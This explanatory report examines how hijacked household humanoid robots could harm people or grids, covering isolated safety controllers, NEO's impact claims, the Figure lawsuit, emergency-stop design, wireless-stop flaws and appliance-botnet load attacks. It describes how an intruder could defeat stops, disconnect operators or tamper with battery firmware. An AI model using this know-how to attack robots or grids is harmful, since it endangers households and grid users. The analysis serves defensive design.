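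A more recent design, BlueBox, puts a mathematically checked safety controller on isolated hardware. According to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), it can veto a command that would flip a drone over or take it outside a permitted area. Simplex mainly protects the controller and firmware, according to the same survey. If an intruder can falsify the safety controller's position readings, the safety controller may allow a dangerous movement.

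The survey also covers designs that restart an infected controller or switch to a backup, and rely on the machine's inertia to keep it stable in the meantime. A two-legged robot has very little time for this before it falls. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres above its ankles and nothing corrects its balance, a lean of 2 degrees grows to 20 degrees in about 0.8 seconds. The safety controller of a walking humanoid must therefore be able to balance or lower the robot by itself, which requires a more complicated program than capping torque does.

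### Safety controllers for humanoids in 2026

The most detailed recent designs come from chip suppliers. On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware, software and inspection services for robot makers. Its main computer, IGX Thor, combines powerful AI processors with a "functional safety island", a smaller group of processors that monitors the rest.

The island is on the same chip as the AI processors but has its own memory, power supply and clocks, according to NVIDIA. The circuit board that holds the chip also has a safety microcontroller. The microcontroller comes closer to meeting the condition of separate hardware, because a flaw in the main chip wouldn't automatically affect it.

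NVIDIA describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable". SIL stands for safety integrity level, which measures how reliably a protective function works under the industrial standard IEC 61508. For a function that runs constantly, level 3 allows less than one dangerous hardware failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years. This rate doesn't include failures that an intruder causes. "Capable" means that a maker can use the part in a system designed for that level, but the finished robot still needs its own assessment.

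Certification was also still in progress at the time of the announcement. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reported that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was inspecting IGX Thor and its software to see whether they were ready for certification. The software core already had a certificate under ISO 26262, but that standard is for road vehicles. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers customers to the inspectors' documents to find out what any certificate covers.

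Separate power and clocks help the safety island keep working when another part of the chip fails, but software on the AI processors may still be able to change the island's program or settings. Protection against an intruder depends most on whether it can. A robot maker could also undermine the separation by updating the island and the AI processors through the same unprotected channel, or by letting the island raise an alarm but not cut motor power.

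Agility Robotics is the first humanoid maker to adopt parts of Halos. Its Digit robot, which works in warehouses and factories for companies such as Amazon and Toyota, will use IGX Thor and the Halos software to detect people, according to Quartz (2026). This could let the robot stop before it reaches someone, but an intruder who controlled the main computer could defeat the system if that computer could keep the robot moving after a warning.

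A maker could instead use a small safety microcontroller from another supplier to run a joint's torque-limiting program without any AI processor. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments are among the companies contributing sensors, safety microcontrollers and other chips to Halos. Buying a safety microcontroller doesn't satisfy the other four conditions, which depend on how the maker wires it, who can change its program and what it compares its settings with.

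Certified safety was still at an early stage even for industrial humanoids in August 2026, when *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) presented a feasibility study. Surve and colleagues had already recommended hard limits at the control level and automatic recovery for humanoids in general. Neither certification against faults nor a hard limit in the main computer's software would be enough to meet the five conditions.

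There is not yet good evidence that any household humanoid meets all these conditions. Laflamme claims that root access to the G1 could disable its collision checks, which suggests that those checks don't meet the first condition. 1X advertises NEO's soft body and off-limits rooms, and Musk has promised several ways to switch Optimus off, but these features don't show whether an independent controller limits the motors.

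To settle whether an attacker who controls the main computer can defeat the safety controller, a maker would have to publish a diagram of every connection to the controller and explain who can change its software and how. An independent laboratory could then gain root access to the main computer, as the Alias team did on the G1, and try to exceed the torque limit, change the limit, and stop the safety controller from cutting power. It should test the robot as sold, since the physical connections and maintenance ports can differ from those in a chip supplier's design.

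## Weak bodies and emergency stops

A robot that is too light and weak to injure anyone seriously stays that way even when an intruder controls every computer in it, including the safety controller. An emergency stop that cuts the motors' power through a plain electrical switch also still works in that case. However, a weak robot can do fewer chores, and a two-legged robot falls over when its motors lose power.

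### NEO's light, soft body

NEO weighs 30 kilograms, about as much as a nine-year-old child, and its soft lattice gives way on contact. Its motors move the joints by pulling on cords, a system 1X calls Tendon Drive.

The type of drive affects how hard an arm hits. Most robot arms use small, fast motors with gears that multiply their torque. The gears also multiply the motor's *inertia*, its resistance to a change of speed, by the square of the gear ratio. If the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, the gears multiply its inertia at the joint by 10,000. A ratio of 10 multiplies it by only 100. When a highly geared arm hits someone, the person's body has to stop the spinning motor as well as the arm.

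According to The Robot Report, 1X claims that its motors have the highest torque density "on earth". A motor with more torque needs less gearing, so the claim fits the low inertia that 1X advertises. A person can push a backdrivable joint backwards against its motor. 1X puts the "backdrivability" of its drives at 95% but doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

A remote intruder can't change NEO's body but could use its motors' full speed and strength. By 1X's figures, NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second, runs at up to 6.2 m/s and moves its hands at up to 8 m/s. Each arm can hold 18 pounds. Fortune (2026) notes that NEO moves slowly, but this reflects its normal software and the people steering it. A hijacker could make it move faster unless something outside the main computer prevented it.

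1X also states that NEO scores below 250 on the *head injury criterion* (HIC), a measure from car crash tests. It combines how sharply a blow accelerates the head with how long the acceleration lasts. For a steady acceleration, the formula is:

HIC = *t* × *a*^2.5

Here *t* is the time in seconds and *a* is the acceleration in multiples of gravity. A blow that accelerates the head at 57 times gravity for a hundredth of a second scores about 245. US crash-test rules allow scores of up to 700 for a dummy representing an average man and 390 for one representing a one-year-old. A score below 250 would therefore be reassuring if it covered the worst blow NEO could deliver.

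1X doesn't say whether the figure refers to a swinging hand, a walking robot or a falling one, or whose head it hits. The criterion also leaves out injuries that aren't caused by the head accelerating, such as those from a finger in an eye or a weight on a child's chest.

No independent laboratory appears to have published an impact test of NEO. Few outsiders have had the chance, since 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Anyone who has a NEO can weigh it, but testing the claims about impacts requires a crash-test dummy and deliberately making the robot move unsafely.

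### Could a person outrun it or overpower it?

When Musk introduced Optimus in August 2021, he promised that it would be "slow enough so you can run from it, and most likely overpower it", as Quartz reports. Tesla is not yet selling Optimus, so buyers can't test that promise. NEO is a useful comparison because 1X designed it for homes and advertises its gentleness.

NEO's top running speed is 6.2 metres per second, or about 14 miles per hour. At that pace it would cover 100 metres in 16 seconds, faster than many adults and nearly all small children can run. Its stated top speed has almost doubled since 2024, when it was 7.5 miles per hour, according to IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores*. Few homes have room for NEO to reach full speed, which would take nearly 10 metres if it gained 2 metres per second every second. But a person in a small room would also have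 no space to run away.

Most healthy adults could probably overpower NEO, which weighs less than half as much as they do. Holding back one of its arms would be harder. 1X rates the drives to briefly handle three times their normal load. If the normal load is the arm's 18-pound payload, the arm might briefly pull with 54 pounds of force, or about 240 newtons. A healthy adult can resist that for a moment, but a frail person may not be able to.

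Humanoid robots don't have to be this weak. Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026) describes the Neo1, a robot made by the Chinese company NeodraDynamics and unrelated to 1X's robot. It is intended for ports, stands four metres tall, weighs 1.2 tonnes and has hydraulic arms that are supposed to lift 500 kilograms. A person couldn't overpower it but could walk away from it, because it can't yet walk by itself and gets its power through a cable. Musk's promise is best treated as a design goal that each maker can adopt or ignore.

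### The Figure lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, alleges that the company built a far more dangerous robot and wanted to put it in homes. He sued Figure on 21 November 2025 in federal court in the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

In the complaint described in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025), Gruendel alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. He alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash and narrowly missing an employee, and that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. He also claims that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop, and that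 it removed another physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Figure fired Gruendel on 2 September 2025, days after he sent his most detailed written warnings. He says the company gave "change in business direction" as the reason. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that he was "terminated for poor performance" and called his allegations falsehoods that the company would discredit in court. Gruendel points to a raise and a good performance review from that summer. Figure could cite his LinkedIn post of 30 June that praised the company's "safety-forward approach", though the post was mainly about the battery.

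The impact tests are the most important evidence but also the hardest for outsiders to judge. Kalil gives a multiple of the pain threshold but no force in newtons, and the threshold differs between a forehead and a thigh. The speed of the arm and the hardness of the target would matter too. The dent in the refrigerator is weaker evidence, because the damage to a thin steel door depends on the shape of the robot's fist as well as the force. If Figure has the test records Gruendel describes, a court could order it to produce them.

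Even a judgment might not settle how dangerous the robot is. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an analysis by a French law firm, explains that Gruendel is suing under California laws that protect employees who report dangers. One of these laws treats a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The court may therefore have to decide only why Figure dismissed him and whether he reasonably believed his warnings. No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

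The allegations concern Figure 02, a model that has also worked in a car factory. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for its ten-month pilot in South Carolina, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Such barriers can protect workers from a strong robot whether a fault or a hijacker makes it move, but a family can't fence off a robot that has to work next to them on tasks such as folding towels.

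### Why a fall can be worse than a collision

A moving robot's energy depends on its mass, *m*, and its speed, *v*. If the 41-kilogram G1 walks at 1 metre per second, its energy is:

½*mv*² = ½ × 41 × 1² ≈ 20 joules

When the robot falls, it releases energy that depends on its mass, gravity (*g*, 9.8 metres per second squared) and the distance its centre of mass drops, *h*. For a drop of half a metre:

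*mgh* = 41 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 200 joules

That is about the energy of a 20-kilogram sack of cement dropped from one metre. If someone cuts the motors' power to stop the robot from walking into a child, and it falls on the child instead, it can hit with ten times the energy the collision would have had.

The same formulas give these figures for NEO, assuming that the part of the arm behind a blow weighs 1.5 kilograms:

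| Movement | Energy |
|---|---|
| Walking at 1.4 metres per second | 29 joules |
| Swinging a hand at 8 metres per second | 48 joules |
| Falling, with a half-metre drop | 147 joules |
| Running at 6.2 metres per second | 577 joules |

NEO weighs less than the G1, so it falls with about a quarter less energy. A soft cover reduces the force of the impact by spreading it over a longer distance. Suppose 100 joules go into the person underneath. If the cover and the person's body together compress by 2 centimetres, the average force is 5,000 newtons (100 ÷ 0.02). At 5 centimetres, it is 2,000 newtons.

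In a real accident, only part of the energy reaches the person. Someone standing can stagger backwards when a robot walks into them, which reduces the force of the impact, but a toddler under a falling robot is trapped against the floor.

Falls are also likely to be common. Fortune reports that NEO sometimes falls over, and SMARTmania says it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in a press trial.

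### Three ways to stop a robot

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for electrical equipment, defines three categories of machine stop, numbered 0 to 2. These categories suit a factory arm bolted to the floor better than a robot on two legs.

| Kind of stop | What happens to the motors | What a standing biped does |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | They lose power at once | It collapses in whatever direction it was leaning |
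| Category 1 | They bring the machine to a stop, then lose power | It can sit or kneel before the power goes off |
| Category 2 | They hold the machine still and keep their power | It stays upright, making small balancing movements |

For ordinary machines, an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine in a category 2 stop still has power and could start moving again. An intruder who still controlled a robot in a category 2 stop could order it to start moving again.

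A controlled stop followed by a power cut is generally the best choice for a biped next to a child. If the robot lowers its centre of mass by half a metre over two seconds, its average downward speed is 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, a 41-kilogram robot has only 1.3 joules of kinetic energy, because the motors absorb the rest of the energy released as it descends.

But two seconds is a long time if the robot is already hitting someone. A hand that moves at 8 metres per second could strike several times before the robot sat down. The robot could avoid this by treating its arms and legs differently:

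1. The stop button cuts power to the arms at once.
2. A separate safety controller keeps the legs balanced and prevents the robot from taking a step towards anyone.
3. The safety controller lowers the robot to the floor.
4. A simple electrical timer cuts power to the legs after a few seconds, whether or not the robot is down.

A limp arm does much less damage than a falling body. If it weighs 2.5 kilograms and its centre of mass drops 0.4 metres, it releases about 10 joules. The arm should also be easy to push away. Many industrial arms lock their brakes when they lose power, which stops them from dropping their load but could leave a person trapped in the robot's grip. Joints like NEO's, which people can push backwards, would release the person if they had no brakes, but the robot would also drop whatever it was holding.

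The timer limits how long a hijacker can keep the robot standing. If the safety controller works, the robot is already sitting when the timer runs out. If the hijacker has defeated the controller, the robot falls, which is still usually better than letting it chase someone.

A maker can soften that fall without any software. If a switch short-circuits a motor's windings when the power goes off, the turning motor generates a current that resists its movement, so the knees fold more slowly. The effect tends to be weaker in motors with little gearing, so a robot like NEO might also need springs or dampers in its legs.

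A robot with a wide, heavy base on wheels avoids most of the problem because it stays upright without power. A maker could give it a category 0 stop that wouldn't make it fall, even if its computer were poorly designed. However, a robot with this base couldn't climb stairs.

### A standard for robots that balance

The main safety standards don't resolve these trade-offs. IEEE (2025), the professional body for electrical engineers, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active control. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of moving around.

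A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for workplaces. It covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". It is supposed to deal with all significant hazards when people use these robots as intended or misuse them in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

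The standard was still a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, ISS. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which national standards bodies were reviewing before a wider vote on a draft international standard. No later stage was on public record by December. Novanta, a parts supplier in the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. European standards bodies began work on adopting the standard in January 2026, according to DIN, their German member.

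Household buyers will benefit only indirectly, because the published scope excludes robots in homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by a remote operator, and the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. The scope doesn't mention hijacking. A maker could argue that a takeover isn't foreseeable misuse of its robot, but that would be hard to defend after the public attacks on the G1.

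For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots. A broader standard, ISO 25874, was still a working draft in January 2026. It would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, including those used by people of "any age or ability", according to DPS's *ISO/WD 25874*, a listing from Albania's standards body. Until such work is finished, makers can sell two-legged household robots without a specific international rule on what the stop button should do when a toddler is next to the robot.

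### Wireless stops that an intruder can press or block

A button on the robot's body can stop the motors directly, but someone has to get close enough to press it. Although a wireless stop works from across the room, an attacker may be able to block the owner's signal or send a stop signal too.

Both faults appeared in the Vision 60, the four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics whose open Wi-Fi controls let strangers steer it. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, lists three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app:

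| What was missing | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A login for the control page | Steer the robot and press play, pause, stop or emergency stop | 8.7 |
| A check on who joins a session | Join the real operator's session with a modified app, without being noticed | 7.7 |
| Protection for messages between operator and robot | Disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control | 8.7 |

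INCIBE lists none of these flaws as exploited. The last one is the most worrying for safety because, if the operator's only emergency stop is in the app, an attacker who disconnects the app also disables the stop. The attacker could then steer the robot towards someone even with the operator watching. A button on the robot that cut power without using the network would still work, but the operator would have to reach it.

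A household robot could use a wireless emergency stop that an attacker can trigger but not block. A handheld remote would send a short "keep going" message 20 times a second, and the robot would stop whenever four in a row failed to arrive. Jamming the radio would therefore stop the robot. Each message would need a number that increases each time and a code calculated with a secret key, so that an attacker couldn't forge messages or replay old ones. The receiver would have to connect directly to the safety controller or the power switch, because a hijacked main computer could falsely report that the messages were still arriving.

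Missing four messages at that rate takes 0.2 seconds. NEO would walk 28 centimetres in that time, but its hand could travel 1.6 metres, so the robot still needs limits on its arm speed. The owner would also have to carry the remote or accept that the robot stops whenever it is out of range. The robot would also stop if the remote's battery ran out.

Anyone with a jammer could still stop such a robot as often as they liked. A category 0 stop could make it fall each time, perhaps on the stairs or beside a cot, while a controlled stop would usually make it sit down, which would only inconvenience its owner. A wireless stop that anyone can trigger is therefore acceptable on a biped only if the robot can stop safely.

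### What a weak body can't prevent

A force limit that makes a robot's flat hand harmless does little to prevent injuries from tools such as knives, or from hot liquids. A litre of boiling water weighs one kilogram, an eighth of what NEO can hold in one arm. Water at only 60°C can cause a deep burn within about five seconds, and children's thinner skin burns sooner.

A hijacked robot would need even less strength to start a fire. It could put a tea towel on a hot hob or move a candle under a curtain while the family slept. 1X's initial block on cooking is a software rule, which an intruder with root access might remove. A cooker with its own timer or heat sensor would offer better protection, as long as the robot couldn't control the cooker.

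A robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. Besides letting in a burglar, it could lock someone in a cellar or move a walking frame or an inhaler out of reach. A bolt or key takes only a few newtons to move. A household can prevent some of this harm by locking up medicines and sharp knives or by using a door lock that needs a code the robot doesn't have, though the robot's cameras may see the owner enter it.

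Even a gentle push can be dangerous for frail people. If a robot knocks an elderly person off balance, most of the energy in the accident comes from the person's own fall. A 60-kilogram person whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres hits the floor with about 470 joules, more than 20 times the energy of the walking G1. If the person breaks a hip on the floor, a softer robot would barely have changed the injury.

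Elderly and disabled people may have the most to gain from a household robot. 1X hopes that NEO will eventually help them, though it admits that such uses still need work, according to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. To help someone out of a chair, a robot must be able to support much of their weight, which also makes it strong enough to push them over. A maker could reduce the risk by keeping the general-purpose robot weak and selling a separate lifting aid with a wide base and a single slow movement.

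## Robots as loads on the power grid

Unlike most household machines, a humanoid robot keeps running when unplugged, because it charges a battery from the mains and runs on that. Unitree advertises about two hours of use per charge for the G1, and 1X advertises about four hours for NEO. A hijacked robot's battery would last longer if the robot mostly stood still and run out sooner if it ran.

Turning off the electricity to the whole house could make things worse, because people would have to get away from the robot in the dark. It would also turn off the router, which would cut off an intruder using the home Wi-Fi but not one using the robot's own 5G connection. It wouldn't stop a program already on the robot.

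Unplugging the charger still helps, because a robot that can dock by itself could otherwise recharge and keep running for days. To stop the robot at once, someone has to disconnect its motors from the battery, either with a stop button or by pulling the battery out if the design allows it.

### When a charger carries more than power

An ordinary charger turns the alternating current from the socket into direct current for the battery and cannot send the robot commands. Someone who controlled the local power supply could cut it or damage the charger with a surge, but couldn't use it to take control of the robot.

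A charging dock with a data link can give an intruder a way into the robot. A maker might add the link so that the robot can download updates while it charges. If the dock connects to both the home network and the robot's main computer, an intruder who takes over the dock has a wired connection to that computer. An owner who has switched off the robot's radios may think it is offline even though it goes online through the dock every night. House wiring can also carry data, as it does for powerline network adapters, but only if the charger contains a suitable modem.

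A maker can limit the risk by letting the dock and the robot exchange only a few numbers, such as the battery's temperature and the charging current. If the dock also delivers updates, the robot has to check their signatures as carefully as it would for wireless updates.

Some smart chargers also receive commands from an *aggregator*, a company that adjusts the electricity use of many customers' devices to help balance the grid. Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025), in *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, warn that an attacker who hacks an aggregator could control hundreds or thousands of devices at once. If these included robots' chargers, the attacker could switch the charging on and off without hijacking any robot.

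### Tampering with the battery

A lithium-ion battery can catch fire if it is overcharged or overheats. To prevent this, a small computer called the *battery management system* measures voltage, current and temperature, and disconnects the battery when a reading leaves the permitted range. An intruder who replaced this computer's firmware might raise the limits or make it report a hot battery as cool.

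There appears to be no public report of an attacker setting a robot's battery on fire, even in a laboratory. The closest evidence comes from other devices. In 2011 the security researcher Charlie Miller rewrote the firmware in Apple laptop batteries, which Apple had left with default passwords. He ruined several batteries but didn't set any on fire. In 2020 Tencent's Xuanwu Lab altered the firmware in fast phone chargers so that they supplied more voltage than the phones could take, which burned out components. Of the 35 chargers the lab tested, 18 were vulnerable.

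Whether an intruder could start a fire in a humanoid depends on protections that software can't change. Many battery packs have a second circuit with a fixed voltage limit, or a fuse that permanently disconnects an overheating pack. These work even if the intruder controls the battery management system.

An intruder who controls the robot's arms has easier ways to start a fire than through the battery. But a battery fire wouldn't require the robot to move, and an intruder could try to cause one in thousands of homes with a single fake update. A household can reduce the danger by charging the robot near a smoke alarm and away from bedrooms and exits.

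### The original argument about appliance botnets

Hijacked robots might also disrupt the electricity supply for people who don't own a robot. A *botnet* is a group of hijacked devices under one attacker's control. If a botnet switched on enough heaters, or started enough robots charging, demand for electricity would suddenly exceed supply.

The grid's generators would then slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current would fall below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). The energy stored in the spinning generators slows the fall. If *P* is the sudden extra load in gigawatts, *E* the stored energy in gigajoules and *f* the normal frequency, the frequency at first falls by this much each second:

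*f* × *P* ÷ (2 × *E*)

Great Britain's grid operator aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules of energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, according to *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025). With that minimum, an extra gigawatt of demand would lower the grid's frequency from 50 hertz by about 0.26 hertz per second (50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 96)). If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 48.8 hertz in under five seconds, and the grid would start *load shedding*, automatically disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. In practice, batteries and power plants held in reserve respond within seconds, so an attacker would have to switch on a large load almost all at once.

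In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) first argued that a botnet of household appliances could do this. The Princeton researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the appliances, rather than hacking any themselves. They counted each air conditioner as 1 kilowatt and each water heater as 5, and simulated what would happen when many switched on together.

Researchers tested how changes in demand affect frequency on a small model grid with 315 megawatts of demand. A 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect. Causing that rise would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. The researchers also studied overloaded power lines using data from Poland's grid. With the summer 2008 data, a rise of only 1%, or about 210,000 air conditioners, set off a chain of 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. With the summer 2004 data, the same rise caused one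 line to fail and nobody lost power.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't fully modelled the protections that limit such failures, so their results might reflect the worst case. They also noted that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce. All hijacked devices would also have to be on the same grid, they noted.

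### What the grid's own protections change

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added the missing protections. On the same kind of small model grid, a 15% rise in demand disconnected every generator when they left out load shedding. When they included it, the grid cut off 15% of demand and the generators kept running.

They then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. A 1% rise in demand had no serious effect. A 10% rise caused the grid to shed 5% of its load. Even a 30% rise didn't cause a complete blackout, although parts of the grid began to run at different frequencies.

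Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could bring down most of Poland's grid. Operators normally have to keep a grid running after the loss of any single component, such as a power plant or a line. In Texas that meant holding at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, almost 4% of peak demand. They concluded that the Polish model didn't meet this rule. Their criticism makes a nationwide collapse from a small botnet much less plausible, but people still lose power when load shedding disconnects them.

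*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) partly answered Cardenas's own earlier rebuttal. It confirmed that a botnet spread evenly across a grid rarely caused a blackout in simulations, but found that one concentrated in a weak part of the grid succeeded much more often, because distant generators couldn't make up the local shortage. Someone who hijacked household robots could concentrate an attack in this way by using only the robots in a weak area, if enough of their owners lived there.

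The table converts the studies' thresholds into robots, assuming that each draws 0.5 kilowatts while charging.

| Study and grid | Sudden extra load | Result in the simulation | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, small model grid | About 90 MW | Every generator disconnects | 180,000 |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland in 2008 | 210 MW | 86% of demand cut off | 420,000 |
| Huang and colleagues, North American region | 823 MW | No protection needed | 1.6 million |
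| Maksud and Lakshminarayana, Great Britain without batteries | 1,027 MW | Load shedding | 2.1 million |
| Maksud and Lakshminarayana, Great Britain with 500 MW of batteries | 1,541 MW | Load shedding | 3.1 million |
| Huang and colleagues, North American region | 8,227 MW | Load shedding of 5% | 16.5 million |

The British figure with batteries is more realistic, because the grid operator already pays battery owners to respond to sudden changes in frequency.

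Real accidents also show how much a grid can withstand. In April 2023, according to Myrén and colleagues, Sweden suddenly lost 2,130 megawatts of generation, including two nuclear reactors. The frequency fell to 49.3 hertz within eight seconds, but reserves and imports stopped the fall before load shedding began. The researchers argue that attackers could already imitate such accidents, because Sweden had an estimated 1,747 megawatts of remotely adjustable devices in 2025. That is less than the April 2023 loss. It would be enough to match two smaller accidents they describe, of 1,400 and 1,675 megawatts, but only if an attacker controlled nearly all of those devices.

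### Six megawatts today, five gigawatts one day

Omdia's estimate of 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 gives a tiny load. If all of them charged at once at 0.5 kilowatts each, they would draw:

13,000 × 0.5 kW = 6,500 kW = 6.5 megawatts

The same robots would also be spread over several countries' grids. Ten million robots charging together would be a different matter:

10,000,000 × 0.5 kW = 5,000,000 kW = 5 gigawatts

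Grid operators in continental Europe size their fastest reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, according to the *System Defence Plan* of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Italy's energy regulator, ARERA (2025), published the same figure for both a sudden shortage and a sudden surplus. Operators amended their rules for sizing this reserve in December 2025 (ENTSO-E, *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves*, 2025), so 3 gigawatts is best treated as the figure for 2025.

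Ten million robots in continental Europe could therefore exceed the reserve, but that wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker would need 2 to 3.5 times the reserve to shift the frequency by 1 hertz. With a 3-gigawatt reserve, that is 6 to 10.5 gigawatts, or 12 to 21 million robots. In an earlier paper, *Grid Shock*, Dabrowski, Ullrich and Weippl (2017) calculated a lower figure, with 2.5 to 9.8 million infected devices potentially enough to attack the European grid. But Huang and colleagues criticise that model for treating all the generators as one large machine.

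Ten million humanoids are also a long way off. IDC forecasts worldwide shipments of just over 510,000 by 2030. If all of them charged in Europe at once, they would draw about 255 megawatts, less than a tenth of the reserve.

Even ten million robots probably couldn't suddenly add 5 gigawatts of demand. If each robot needed two hours of charging a day, spread evenly over day and night, about 830,000 would be charging at any moment, drawing 0.42 gigawatts that the grid was already supplying. Many of the others would have full batteries, which can't draw more power, or would have to walk to their docks before charging. To get close to 5 gigawatts, an attacker would first have to stop most of the robots from charging for hours, and many owners would notice that theirs had run flat.

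Robots could also start charging together without an attacker. Millions might start at midnight to use a cheap night tariff, and every docked robot with a partly empty battery might start as soon as electricity returned after a power cut. A grid is especially sensitive then, and Soltan and colleagues found that a sudden rise in demand could disrupt the restart.

A random delay in each charger would help with both problems. If ten million chargers started at random times over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 8 megawatts a second instead of jumping by 5 gigawatts. Britain already requires such a delay in home chargers for electric cars. The delay works against a hijacker only if it is in a part of the charger that neither the robot nor the cloud can change.

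Specialists didn't regard appliance botnets as an urgent danger when the first studies appeared. Route Fifty (2019) reports that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered attacks by such botnets unlikely, though they could become more likely. It also describes later work on planning a grid to withstand them. In a test on a model of New England's grid, this planning raised operating costs by about 6% and made the grid better able to withstand a 9% jump in demand.

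### Why solar inverters are a greater concern

An *inverter* turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. If someone switches off many inverters at once, the grid loses supply, which lowers the frequency just as a sudden rise in demand does.

A typical home solar system can supply about 5 kilowatts in full sun, ten times what one robot is assumed to draw. An attacker would need the inverters of 600,000 such systems to remove 3 gigawatts of supply, but six million robots to add 3 gigawatts of load. Inverters at large solar farms handle far more power than those in homes. Solar inverters are also already connected and running on a sunny day, while robots would have to be docked and not fully charged. At night, though, solar inverters without batteries supply no power to cut off.

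The US government listed foreign-made inverters as a security risk on the same day as foreign-made robots. According to the security finding published by the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), weaknesses in inverters' remote connections could "enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters", while robots could be used for surveillance or controlled remotely by someone else. The finding is a warning, not evidence that anyone has used inverters to attack a grid.

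## US and EU rules for connected robots

The United States and the European Union both restrict which connected robots companies can sell. The US rule depends on where a company builds a robot and buys its parts, while the EU rules depend on how well the robot keeps intruders out, how long its maker repairs it, and how it protects its safety functions.

### How the US Covered List works

Most electronic products need an *equipment authorisation* from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the United States. The FCC also keeps the Covered List, which names equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list can't get a new authorisation, so companies can't legally sell new models in the United States.

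On 28 July 2026, the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a day after a group of agencies convened by the White House sent its finding. The FCC can't change the list on its own and has to carry out what the security agencies determine (FCC, 2026).

*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, sets out the definition. A robot has to meet every condition:

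- It can move or find its way on the ground.
- It works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any dock.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It has a wired or wireless network link of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- Software on the robot or elsewhere controls its navigation, data collection or remote commands.

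The definition excludes cars, drones, medical devices and robot arms fixed in one place. It includes humanoids, and the FCC confirmed in its guidance that it also includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers. An Eiliko toy is too light to count, and a robot connected only by a slow LoRa radio would probably be excluded too, although neither the toy nor that kind of link has proved secure.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product" under US government purchasing rules. To qualify, its maker must manufacture it in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total component cost, according to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. (The National Law Review gives 70%, but three other law firms' analyses agree on 75%.) A US-made robot with $10,000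 of components, $7,000 of them American, would qualify in 2028 but not in 2029. German and Japanese parts count as foreign, just as Chinese ones do.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the purchasing rules waive the component test for commercially available off-the-shelf products. If household robots qualify, a company could assemble Chinese parts in an American factory and avoid the listing. It is unclear whether a new model can qualify before anyone has bought it.

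### What companies can still sell

People who already own a foreign-produced robot can keep using it, and shops can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorised before the listing. The listing doesn't affect purchases by federal agencies either.

Makers can also keep fixing the software of authorised robots. A 2025 rule bars changes to equipment on the list, but the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that protect consumers, including security patches, until at least 1 January 2029.

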